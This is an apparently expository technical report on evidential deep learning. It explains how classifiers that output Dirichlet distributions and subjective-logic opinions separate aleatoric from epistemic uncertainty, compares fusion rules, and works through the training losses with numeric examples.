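# Evidential deep learning and neural networks that output subjective opinions

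## Class probabilities, Dirichlet distributions and two kinds of uncertainty

Evidential deep learning is a method for training neural network classifiers to output, along with each prediction, a measure of how much evidence supports it. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced it in 2018. An ordinary classifier turns an input such as a photograph into one probability per class. An evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A wide distribution should indicate that the training data provided little evidence about that input. In medicine or driving, a system could use this to pass its less certain predictions to a person.

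*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) extends the name "evidential deep learning" to a family of networks that fall back on a uniform prior when the input is unknown, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps it for the 2018 method and its descendants. The narrower sense is more convenient, so this report uses "EDL" for the 2018 method and its descendants, and "Dirichlet network" for any classifier with a Dirichlet output.

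### What one probability vector leaves out

A neural classifier for K classes ends in K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The p_k are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p_y over the training examples, where y is the correct class of each example. The predicted class is the one with the largest p_k, and that value commonly serves as the classifier's confidence.

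A three-class softmax classifier can output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for two different reasons. The training set may have held thousands of similar inputs, with their labels split evenly among the classes. The output then accurately describes a mixed population, and more data would not change it. Alternatively, the training set may have held nothing similar, so no evidence favoured any class. In that case, a few labelled examples might be enough to show which class is most likely. Someone choosing which inputs to label next should therefore spend the labelling budget on the unfamiliar ones, but the output alone doesn't identify them.

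Ideally, a softmax classifier would split probability evenly between the classes on unfamiliar inputs. But Corbière (2022) notes in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* that modern networks tend to give over-confident predictions in situations absent from their training data.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the label, and more data cannot remove it. It arises when classes overlap (a scrawled 0 can look like a 6), measurements are noisy or annotators make mistakes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, so more data should reduce it. If a weather forecaster is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. If she puts the chance at 20% based on very few observations, a large part of her uncertainty is epistemic.

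*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to these two kinds of uncertainty. The terms are older, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) argue that "irreducible" usually means irreducible within a chosen model, with quantum randomness as the exception. Their example is a die roll, which is random to anyone who does not track the die's motion but predictable, in principle, to someone who does. In classification, two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available. This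 lowers the aleatoric uncertainty, but the richer model needs more data to fit, so the epistemic uncertainty can go up.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs only if it is the right kind of data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns nothing about chest X-rays from another million cat pictures. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a richer source of information removes. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, had already given uncertainty from a mismatch between training and test data a separate name, distributional uncertainty. Their follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), treats "distributional" and "epistemic" as synonyms, which is precise enough for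 most purposes here.

### Collecting many predictions

The older way to tell the two kinds apart is to gather many predictions for the same input and see how far they disagree. A Bayesian neural network does this by replacing its fixed weights θ with a probability distribution over weights. Bayes' rule combines a prior with the training data D to give a posterior p(θ | D), and the prediction for an input x averages over it:

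p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so practitioners draw M sets of weights from an approximate posterior and average the M outputs. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network to get these samples. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on at prediction time makes the output vary slightly from pass to pass. A deep ensemble trains M separate networks from different random starting points. According to Corbière, ensembles have generally given better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout, but they require training and storing M networks. All these methods need several passes per prediction.

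Entropy turns the disagreement into numbers. For a probability vector p it is H(p) = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K), which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the classes are level. The usual decomposition is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The left side represents total uncertainty, the average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. If three ensemble members each output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the average prediction and each member's prediction all have entropy ln 3, or about 1.10, so the mutual information is zero. If each member is instead certain of a different class, the average is still (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with entropy 1.10, but each member's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 1.10. Corbière gives a very similar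 example but swaps the two mutual-information values by mistake.

### The Dirichlet distribution

Each ensemble member contributes one point to the set of possible probability vectors, which for three classes is a triangle with a class at each corner. A Dirichlet distribution replaces the handful of points with a smooth density over the triangle. Its parameters are K positive numbers α = (α_1, …, α_K), with sum S, the Dirichlet strength, and its density is

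Dir(p; α) = Γ(S) / (Γ(α_1) ⋯ Γ(α_K)) × p_1^(α_1 − 1) ⋯ p_K^(α_K − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean and variance of the k-th class probability are

mean = α_k / S

variance = α_k (S − α_k) / (S² (S + 1))

The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution behave like counts. Starting from a Dirichlet prior with parameters α_k and observing N_k examples of each class k gives, by Bayes' rule, another Dirichlet with parameters α_k + N_k. EDL uses this interpretation and a second one, in which the parameters encode a "subjective opinion" that assigns explicit mass to "I do not know".

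Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(100, 100, 100) both have mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first is flat, so every probability vector in the triangle is equally likely, and each class probability has a standard deviation of 0.24. The second is concentrated around the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.027. Malinin and Gales want a network to produce the flat shape for unfamiliar inputs, a sharp central peak for familiar but ambiguous ones, and a sharp peak in a corner for confident predictions.

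If we set α_k = exp(z_k), the logits z_k of an ordinary softmax classifier define a Dirichlet distribution whose mean, α_k / S, is exactly the softmax output. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every α_k by the same factor, which changes S but not the mean. Cross-entropy depends only on the mean, so Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(100, 100, 100), which differ only in S, incur the same loss on every label. S is therefore arbitrary unless the training objective changes to make it informative.

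According to *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, a network that outputs a good Dirichlet would emulate an ensemble and yield the same uncertainty measures in closed form, without sampling. This would save computation, because one forward pass through one network would provide the information in an ensemble's spread of predictions.

Ulmer and colleagues illustrate this on the Iris data, a small set of measurements from three species of flower. They trained a 50-member ensemble, a dropout model sampled 50 times and a single Dirichlet network, then tested each on a point far from all the training data. The ensemble and dropout predictions favoured two of the species, while the Dirichlet network returned an almost uniform density. The demonstration uses only one point in two dimensions. They also caution that such density shapes are idealised, because the usual way of training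 a network does not encourage them.

### Scores read off a Dirichlet

Nobody wants to inspect triangles by eye, and with a thousand classes nobody could. Several numbers summarise the distribution instead.

- The entropy of the mean, H(α / S), measures total uncertainty. The largest mean probability does a similar job with the sign reversed.
- The expected entropy is the average of H(p) over the Dirichlet and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. It equals the sum over classes of (α_k / S)(ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)), where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of ln Γ.
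- Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the expected entropy, as with an ensemble, and stands for epistemic uncertainty.
- Differential entropy measures how spread out the density itself is. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet and can be negative. Malinin and Gales recommend it for unfamiliar inputs, with the proviso that it also picks up some aleatoric uncertainty.
- The strength S is the simplest epistemic score: the lower it is, the less the network has to go on. EDL reports it as K / S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence at all.

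Substituting three sets of parameters into the formulas shows how the scores behave.

| Dirichlet | Entropy of mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 | 3 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 | −4.52 | 300 |
| (100, 1, 1) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 | −7.25 | 102 |

The three epistemic scores separate the first two rows, which have the same entropy of the mean. Mutual information and S both rank (100, 1, 1) as slightly more uncertain than (100, 100, 100), but differential entropy reverses the order because of the aleatoric leakage just mentioned.

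The flat Dirichlet in the first row expresses no knowledge, yet three quarters of its total uncertainty is classed as aleatoric. Its mutual information is also not the highest possible. Dir(0.01, 0.01, 0.01), which puts nearly all its density in the corners, reaches about 1.07, though EDL cannot produce it because EDL never outputs parameters below 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this failure to peak under complete ignorance among several objections to mutual information, and prefers to split the variance of each class label. For a Dirichlet, that split makes the epistemic share exactly 1 / (S + 1) for every class, so the share depends only on S. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that competing definitions have multiplied, but the entropy version is still the standard one in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy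 deep learning* (2026), and most experiments on Dirichlet networks report either that version or S.

### Testing the scores

No data set includes the correct uncertainty for each input, so researchers test uncertainty scores indirectly, by measuring how useful they are.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a score to identify inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Such an input may belong to a class absent from the training data, or to a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of a dog given to a classifier trained on photographs. The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is equivalent to guessing.

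How well a Dirichlet network detects unfamiliar inputs or its own errors can depend on which uncertainty score is used. Malinin and Gales trained a network on handwritten digits, with synthetic outliers as examples of unfamiliar inputs, and tested whether it could distinguish digits from characters in other alphabets. When they added heavy noise to the images in both training and testing, differential entropy still achieved an AUROC of 99.8%. Mutual information from the same network fell to 22.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it was usually higher for the digits than for the foreign characters. The ranking of scores was different for detecting the network's own mistakes on clean digits, where the largest mean probability achieved 99.0% and differential entropy 92.9%.

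Selective classification also aims to catch mistakes, by having the classifier abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. If a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and abstaining on the 200 least confident removes 70 of them, coverage is 80% and the risk drops from 10% to 3.75%. Varying the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

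These tests look only at ranking. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves: among predictions made with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose that of 100 predictions, 60 have a mean confidence of 0.90 and 48 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and 26 are correct, an accuracy of 0.65. With each group in its own bin, ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. With all 100 in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE is only 0.04, because under-confidence in the second group cancels part of the over-confidence in the first. Haußmann and colleagues warn about this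 sensitivity to the bins.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still fail to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. If 70% of inputs belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for every input and so separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

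## Subjective opinions and how they correspond to Dirichlet distributions

EDL's explicit representation of ignorance comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for reasoning from incomplete evidence. Arthur Dempster introduced the central ideas in work on statistical inference, and Glenn Shafer later developed them into a general theory. The theory divides a total of 1 among sets of outcomes, not just among individual outcomes as ordinary probability does, so evidence that doesn't distinguish between two outcomes can support the pair without favouring either.

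A blurred photograph might show a cat, a dog or a fox. The shape of the face might justify a mass of 0.5 on {cat}. The pointed ears are evidence against a dog and might justify another 0.2 on {cat, fox}. The remaining 0.3 goes to the whole set {cat, dog, fox} and favours none of the three animals. The masses are non-negative and sum to one, and the empty set has mass zero.

Belief and plausibility then give lower and upper bounds on the support for each hypothesis. Belief is the total mass on sets that lie inside the hypothesis, and plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. "Cat" has belief 0.5 and plausibility 1, "fox" has 0 and 0.5, and "dog" has 0 and 0.3. A probability of 0.5 for "cat" would require a probability of 0.5 for "dog or fox", but the belief in "dog or fox" is 0 because none of the evidence points specifically to those two.

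### Opinions and projected probability

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang has developed since the 1990s, adds a prior to this scheme. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, an early account, uses the word "opinion" for the representation of a subjective belief, because every belief belongs to some individual. Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016) is the book-length treatment. The definition below follows his *Categories of Belief Fusion* (2018).

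An opinion about a variable with K classes consists of belief masses b, an uncertainty mass u and base rates a. The belief masses and the uncertainty mass sum to one:

b_1 + … + b_K + u = 1

The base rates are prior probabilities, so they also sum to one. In the general form, an opinion can assign belief to any set of classes except the empty set and the full set, so an opinion over ten classes has 1,022 belief masses. EDL uses the simpler multinomial opinion, which assigns belief only to single classes and so cannot include the 0.2 on {cat, fox}.

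In Dempster–Shafer terms, b_k is the mass on the single class k and u is the mass on the whole set. Jøsang calls the two representations technically equivalent but interprets them differently. In subjective logic, evidence consists of observed outcomes. "One of the K classes occurred" is true of every case, so it cannot count as an observation, and u measures the absence of evidence. The base rates are the other difference. Dempster–Shafer theory has no adjustable prior, so when someone needs a single probability per class it divides uncommitted mass equally. Subjective logic divides it according to the base rates, which gives the projected probability:

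p_k = b_k + u a_k

The projected probability always lies between the belief b_k and the plausibility b_k + u. An opinion with u = 1 is called vacuous, and its projected probabilities are the base rates. An opinion with u = 0 is an ordinary probability distribution.

Base rates matter most when evidence is scarce. Jøsang gives an example with two opinions about a proposition whose base rate is 0.1. The first has belief 0.05, disbelief 0.15 and uncertainty 0.80, so its projected probability is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.13, most of it from the base rate. The second has belief 0.68 and uncertainty 0.10, so the base rate contributes only 0.01 to its projected probability of 0.69.

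### The mapping to a Dirichlet distribution

Let e_k ≥ 0 be the evidence for class k, which in subjective logic is a number of observations. The prior counts as W further observations, divided among the classes in proportion to the base rates. Bayes' rule then gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

α_k = e_k + W a_k

and strength S = e_1 + … + e_K + W. Its mean for class k is

α_k / S = e_k / S + (W / S) a_k

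The projected probability b_k + u a_k has the same form. Jøsang's mapping rests on requiring the two to be equal. If they are to agree for every choice of base rates, the terms must match one by one:

b_k = e_k / S

u = W / S

The belief masses b_k and the uncertainty u sum to one, as an opinion requires. To convert an opinion back to a Dirichlet distribution, we compute the evidence e_k = W b_k / u, which gives the parameters α_k = W b_k / u + W a_k.

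For fixed W and base rates, each opinion with u > 0 therefore corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) state this as a theorem in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*. An opinion with u = 0 would need infinite evidence, so it corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution only in the limit. Evidence cannot be negative, so a Dirichlet distribution with any α_k below W a_k has no matching opinion.

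EDL sets the base rates to 1/K and the prior weight to W = K. Then W a_k = 1, and the mapping becomes

α_k = e_k + 1, b_k = e_k / S, u = K / S

Suppose a three-class network outputs the evidence e = (4, 1, 0). The Dirichlet parameters are α = (5, 2, 1) and the strength is S = 8. The opinion has belief masses b = (0.5, 0.125, 0) and uncertainty mass u = 0.375. Each class receives an equal share of the uncertainty mass, 0.125, so the projected probabilities are p = (0.625, 0.25, 0.125), which equals α / S.

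The third class has no evidence, so its probability of 0.125 comes entirely from the prior. With base rates of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the same opinion would project to (0.575, 0.2, 0.225), making the third class more probable than the second. Uniform base rates give every class the same prior probability, even where some classes are known to be rare.

### What the prior weight does

The prior weight W determines how many observations are needed to outweigh the prior. Jøsang uses W = 2 by convention. For two classes with equal base rates, this gives α = (1, 1) when there is no evidence, so every probability is equally likely. For three classes with equal base rates, it gives α = (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which puts extra density towards the edges and corners of the triangle. Setting W = K keeps the no-evidence distribution flat for any number of classes, but more observations are needed to outweigh the prior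 as classes are added.

The evidence (4, 1, 0) leads to quite different opinions under different weights, with uniform base rates throughout:

| W | Belief masses b | u | Projected probabilities p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.571, 0.143, 0) | 0.286 | (0.667, 0.238, 0.095) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.125, 0) | 0.375 | (0.625, 0.25, 0.125) |
| 10 | (0.267, 0.067, 0) | 0.667 | (0.489, 0.289, 0.222) |

An uncertainty mass therefore can't be interpreted without knowing W. As W approaches zero, the projected probabilities depend only on the proportions of the evidence, so (4, 1, 0) gives the same prediction as (400, 100, 0). A larger W makes the total amount of evidence matter more.

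Chen and colleagues argue that subjective logic does not require W = K, and that setting W this way can give strange results. Their example is a 100-class problem in which the network outputs evidence of 100 for one class and zero for the other 99. The projected probability of the favoured class is (100 + 1) / (100 + 100), or about 0.5, and u is also 0.5. With W = 2, the probability would be 0.98. They find the 0.5 probability highly counter-intuitive, but it is the correct Bayesian answer for someone who starts from a flat Dirichlet over 100 classes and then sees 100 observations of one of them. So their objection is to the flat prior, which is a stronger assumption with 100 classes than with two. They respond by tuning W.

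### Vacuity and dissonance

Vacuity is another name for the uncertainty mass u, and is high when there is little evidence of any kind. Dissonance is high when there is plenty of evidence and it supports different classes. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, define dissonance through the balance between each pair of belief masses:

Bal(j, k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k)

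This equals 1 when the two masses are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. For each class k, the dissonance formula averages the balance with all the other classes, weighted by their belief masses. It then multiplies this average by b_k and adds up the results:

dissonance = sum over k of b_k × (sum over j ≠ k of b_j Bal(j, k)) / (sum over j ≠ k of b_j)

In the running example, the first two classes have a balance of 1 − 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.4, and the third has no belief. The dissonance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.25, and the vacuity is 0.375. More evidence in the same 4:1 ratio would lower the vacuity and raise the dissonance towards 0.4.

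When all the belief is on one class, the fraction for that class in the dissonance formula becomes 0/0. Jøsang and colleagues say to treat such fractions as 1, but this gives an opinion with b = (0.6, 0, 0) a dissonance of 0.6, although nothing in it conflicts. Setting the fraction to zero avoids this and matches the value that the formula approaches as the other belief masses shrink to zero.

Vacuity and dissonance distinguish Dirichlet distributions that have the same softmax output. Dir(1, 1, 1) has vacuity 1 and dissonance 0, and Dir(100, 100, 100) has vacuity 0.01 and dissonance 0.99. Gao and colleagues accept equating vacuity with epistemic uncertainty as common usage, but they regard dissonance as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers in different fields also use these terms inconsistently. Jøsang and colleagues describe doubt about whether a die is loaded as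 aleatory, whereas machine learning researchers would call it epistemic because enough throws would settle it.

Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2019) found in *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation using the evidential Framework* that confusing vacuity with dissonance can spoil a network's output. They trained a network to convert a car's radar readings into a map of free and occupied space, using laser scanner maps as targets. Some areas of the target maps were unknown because other objects hid them. An ordinary probability target cannot represent "unknown", and the nearest substitute is 0.5 for free and 0.5 for occupied.

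The network learned to recognise hidden areas with high certainty. It then produced large and equal amounts of evidence for both classes, so its belief in "free", belief in "occupied" and uncertainty mass u approached (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the desired (0, 0, 1). Both outputs project to the same probabilities, so a loss on those probabilities alone would not have distinguished them. Bauer and colleagues added a loss term that pushes u towards 1 wherever the target is unknown.

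### Combining two opinions

Opinions and Dirichlet distributions contain the same information, so subjective logic is useful mainly for its operators, which compute new opinions from existing ones. The fusion operators are the most relevant to classifiers. They merge opinions about the same variable from several sources, such as people, sensors or neural networks.

Suppose that a second network examines the same case and outputs the evidence (0, 3, 0). Its opinion is b = (0, 0.5, 0) with u = 0.5. The simplest way to combine this with the first opinion is to add the evidence, which Jøsang calls cumulative fusion. The total is (4, 4, 0), so S = 11, b = (0.364, 0.364, 0) and u = 0.273. Written directly in terms of the two opinions, with a prime marking the second, the rule is

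b_k(fused) = (b_k u′ + b′_k u) / (u + u′ − u u′)

u(fused) = u u′ / (u + u′ − u u′)

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, use a different rule. Their method handles cases with several kinds of data, or views, such as an image and its caption or two types of medical scan. A separate evidential network processes each view, and the method fuses their opinions case by case, so one type of scan can carry less weight for a patient whose scan is noisy. Training applies a loss to each view's output and another to the fused output.

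The fusion step comes from Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses from two sources and assigns each product to the overlap of the two sets. Products from sets with no overlap represent conflict. The rule throws them away and rescales the rest to sum to one. With belief only on single classes and the whole set, this reduces to

b_k(fused) = (b_k b′_k + b_k u′ + b′_k u) / (1 − C)

u(fused) = u u′ / (1 − C)

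where C is the sum of b_i b′_j over all pairs of different classes. Han and colleagues prefer this reduced form because the full rule can involve up to 2^K masses. The restriction introduces no approximation: single classes and the whole set can only overlap in a single class, the whole set or nothing.

In the example, the conflict is C = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the fused opinion is b = (0.333, 0.417, 0) with u = 0.25. Dempster's rule therefore gives the second class more belief than the first, although the two were tied when the evidence was added.

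The difference comes from the product b_k b′_k, which cumulative fusion lacks. Only the second class has belief from both sources, so only it gains from this product. Converting the fused opinion back to evidence makes the effect easier to see. With W = K, the reduced rule is equivalent to

e_k(fused) = e_k + e′_k + e_k e′_k / K

For the second class this gives 1 + 3 + 3/3 = 5, so the fused evidence is (4, 5, 0). This totals nine units, one more than the sources supplied together. The surplus grows quickly when two confident sources agree. In a ten-class problem, if two views each supply 100 units for the same class, Dempster's rule produces 1,200 units, while addition produces 200.

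The choice of fusion rule depends on how the sources relate to each other and whether they can be wrong. Cumulative fusion assumes that each source brings independent evidence, as in Jøsang's example of a system that checks a person's identity by fingerprint, voice and face. He considers Dempster's rule suitable when the sources' statements are hard constraints, meaning that no source can be wrong and total conflict leaves no solution.

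He illustrates this with numbers that Lotfi Zadeh had used to criticise Dempster's rule. In Zadeh's example, one doctor gives 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, and another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. The rule makes meningitis certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. But if the same numbers describe two friends' preferences among three films, the result makes sense, because they should watch the only film both are willing to see.

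Two networks that classify the same patient are more like the doctors than the friends, since either network can be wrong. But a little uncertainty mass largely removes the problem. If each doctor moves 0.01 of belief from the favoured diagnosis to u, the fused belief is 0.49 for the tumour, 0.49 for concussion and only 0.015 for meningitis. An EDL network always keeps some uncertainty mass because its evidence is finite. The paradox returns only if u becomes very small compared with the belief that both sources assign to the same diagnosis.

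The doctors example also shows why a low fused u is weak grounds for trust. Each doctor started with u = 0.01, and the fused value is 0.005 even though they contradict each other. Han and colleagues prove that fusing another opinion under their rule never raises the uncertainty mass, though conflict makes the reduction smaller. In the running example, their rule gives u = 0.25 when the second network's three units of evidence support the second class, and would have given 0.20 if they had supported the first. Cumulative fusion gives 0.273 in both cases because it depends only on the total evidence. Under both rules, disagreement appears as dissonance, which a user who looks only at u will miss.

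Multiplying two Dirichlet densities and rescaling gives another Dirichlet, with parameters α_k + α′_k − 1. When W = K, this is equivalent to adding the evidence. Han and colleagues use Dempster's rule partly because they see no closed-form way to fuse several Dirichlet distributions, but this product is one. The choice between the rules therefore has to rest on their assumptions or how well they work.

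In their experiments, their method was more accurate than a standard EDL network. On Scene15, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes described by three types of image feature, it reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for the standard network. On a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 98.5% and 97.7%. The main comparison does not include a version of the method that adds evidence instead of using Dempster's rule, so it does not show whether the rule contributed to the gain.

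An extended version of the method also fuses the opinion of a "pseudo-view", built for instance by joining the features of all the original views. This raised accuracy on Scene15 to 71.6%. But the pseudo-view cannot be independent of the views it is built from, so the fusion rule counts the same information twice and the fused uncertainty mass is too low.

For sources that share their evidence, such as jurors who all watched the same trial, Jøsang offers averaging fusion. Averaging the evidence in the running example gives (2, 2, 0) and u = 0.429, higher than the first network's 0.375. Weighted fusion is similar, but sources with no evidence do not affect the result. With three or more sources, repeated averaging in pairs would give the last one too much weight, so *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) gives a formula for weighted fusion that combines all the sources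 at once.

### Counts and activations

The correspondence between opinions and Dirichlet distributions only translates one notation into another, so it converts any non-negative numbers e_1, …, e_K into an opinion, whatever produced them. It could be applied to the exponentiated logits of an ordinary softmax classifier, for example, but the resulting uncertainty u would be meaningless because their total is arbitrary.

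In subjective logic, evidence is a count. Someone who has drawn four red balls and one blue ball from an urn has e = (4, 1), and another person can check the record. An EDL network instead computes evidence by applying an activation function that turns the last layer's real-valued outputs into non-negative numbers. A common choice is softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), which converts a logit of 2 into 2.13 units of evidence. The exponential function would give 7.39, and the squaring function that Bauer and colleagues suggest would give 4. Training can compensate for these differences, but the mapping between opinions and Dirichlet distributions does not require it to.

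Gao and colleagues suggest that "observation" might be less ambiguous than "evidence", since e_k can be interpreted as the number of times class k has occurred. For a new photograph, it is unclear which occurrences e_k would refer to. The training set probably does not contain that photograph, and although it may contain similar ones, the mapping does not define how similar they must be to count. Calling the output "evidence" is therefore a claim about what training has achieved, and it needs support from an analysis of the loss or from experiments.

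Thierry Denœux had already built neural classifiers on Dempster–Shafer theory without Dirichlet distributions, including one published in 2000. That network learns a set of reference points in the input space, called prototypes. Each prototype provides belief about the class of a new input. This belief shrinks with the distance d between the prototype and the input, in proportion to exp(−γ d²), where γ is a learned constant. The rest of the prototype's belief mass goes to the whole set of classes, and Dempster's rule combines the masses from all the prototypes.

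If a single prototype gives belief 0.9 at distance zero and γ = 1, then at distance 2 it gives belief 0.016 and assigns the remaining 0.984 to the whole set. By construction, an input far from every prototype receives a nearly vacuous opinion. The EDL formulas contain no distance to the training data, so the evidence an EDL network assigns to such an input depends on the network's architecture and training.

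## Training a network to output evidence

An evidential network differs from an ordinary classifier in its output layer and its loss. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) changed only these two parts and still trained the network by gradient descent, so it takes about as much computation to train and run as a standard classifier.

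The last layer still computes one logit z_k per class. Instead of softmax, the 2018 network applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each logit to get the evidence e_k for that class. The values α_k = e_k + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which corresponds to an opinion.

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so a softmax classifier cannot give a low score to every class. An evidential network that applies ReLU to each logit separately can output zero evidence for every class, which corresponds to a flat Dirichlet and u = 1. Gao and colleagues call the network an evidence collector and regard its output as a posterior distribution.

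The training data contain a class label for each image but no target amount of evidence, so the loss has to score a Dirichlet distribution against a single label.

### Three losses for a Dirichlet output

Let y be the correct class of a training example, and let y_k equal 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Sensoy and colleagues consider three losses.

The log loss starts from the probability that the Dirichlet assigns to the correct label. If we draw class probabilities p from the Dirichlet and then draw a label from p, the label is y with probability α_y / S. The negative logarithm of this marginal likelihood is

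L_log = ln S − ln α_y

This is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the mean of the Dirichlet.

The expected cross-entropy reverses the order of these steps. It takes the cross-entropy −ln p_y of each possible p and then averages over the Dirichlet, which gives

L_CE = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)

where ψ is the digamma function. L_CE is always larger than L_log, because the average of −ln p_y exceeds −ln of the average whenever p_y varies.

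The expected squared error averages the squared distance between p and the label vector (y_1, …, y_K). The average of p_k² is the squared mean plus the variance, so this loss splits into an error term and a variance term:

L_sq = sum over k of (y_k − α_k / S)² + sum over k of α_k (S − α_k) / (S² (S + 1))

Take the evidence (4, 1, 0) again, with α = (5, 2, 1) and S = 8, and suppose that the first class is correct. The losses are

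L_log = ln 8 − ln 5 = 0.470

L_CE = ψ(8) − ψ(5) = 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.510

L_sq = (0.375² + 0.25² + 0.125²) + (15 + 12 + 7) / 576 = 0.219 + 0.059 = 0.278

Multiplying all three parameters by ten leaves L_log at 0.470, because it depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet. The other two losses also depend on its spread, so they fall to 0.474 and 0.225.

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their trials, the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and were less stable. They give no figures for this and leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

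The squared error never exceeds 2, however wrong the prediction is. If the first class is correct, changing α from (1, 10, 1) to (1, 1000, 1) raises L_sq from 1.56 to 1.99 and L_log from 2.48 to 6.91. A few badly misclassified examples therefore can't dominate training under the squared error, but this loss also distinguishes less sharply between moderate and extreme mistakes.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

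A network trained on L_sq alone can still output some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that treats a large circular shape as evidence for 0, although a 6 can contain the same shape. If the training set has few such sixes, weakening the link between circles and 0 raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps outputting the misleading evidence.

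This does little harm if the correct class still has more evidence. But when the network cannot classify an example correctly, Sensoy and colleagues prefer its total evidence to shrink to zero. They therefore add a penalty based on the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty compares the network's adjusted output with the flat Dirichlet Dir(1, …, 1).

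The adjustment removes the evidence for the correct class. It sets that class's parameter to 1 and leaves the others as they are, which gives a new parameter vector α̃ with sum S̃. The penalty is

KL = ln( Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Γ(α̃_1) ⋯ Γ(α̃_K)) ) + sum over k of (α̃_k − 1)(ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃))

In the example, α = (5, 2, 1) becomes α̃ = (1, 2, 1), and the penalty is ln 3 − 5/6 ≈ 0.265, which comes entirely from the single unit of evidence for the second class. The same formula applied to α would give 1.02, because it would also penalize the four units of correct evidence.

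The total loss for one example is L_sq + λ_t KL, where λ_t = min(1, t / 10) and t is the current epoch (pass through the training data). In epoch 3, the example would contribute 0.278 + 0.3 × 0.265 = 0.357. From epoch 10 onwards it would contribute 0.543, with almost half coming from the penalty. Sensoy and colleagues phase the penalty in because the network misclassifies many examples at first. A full penalty from the start could push the network's outputs for these examples to the flat Dirichlet before it had learned to classify them.

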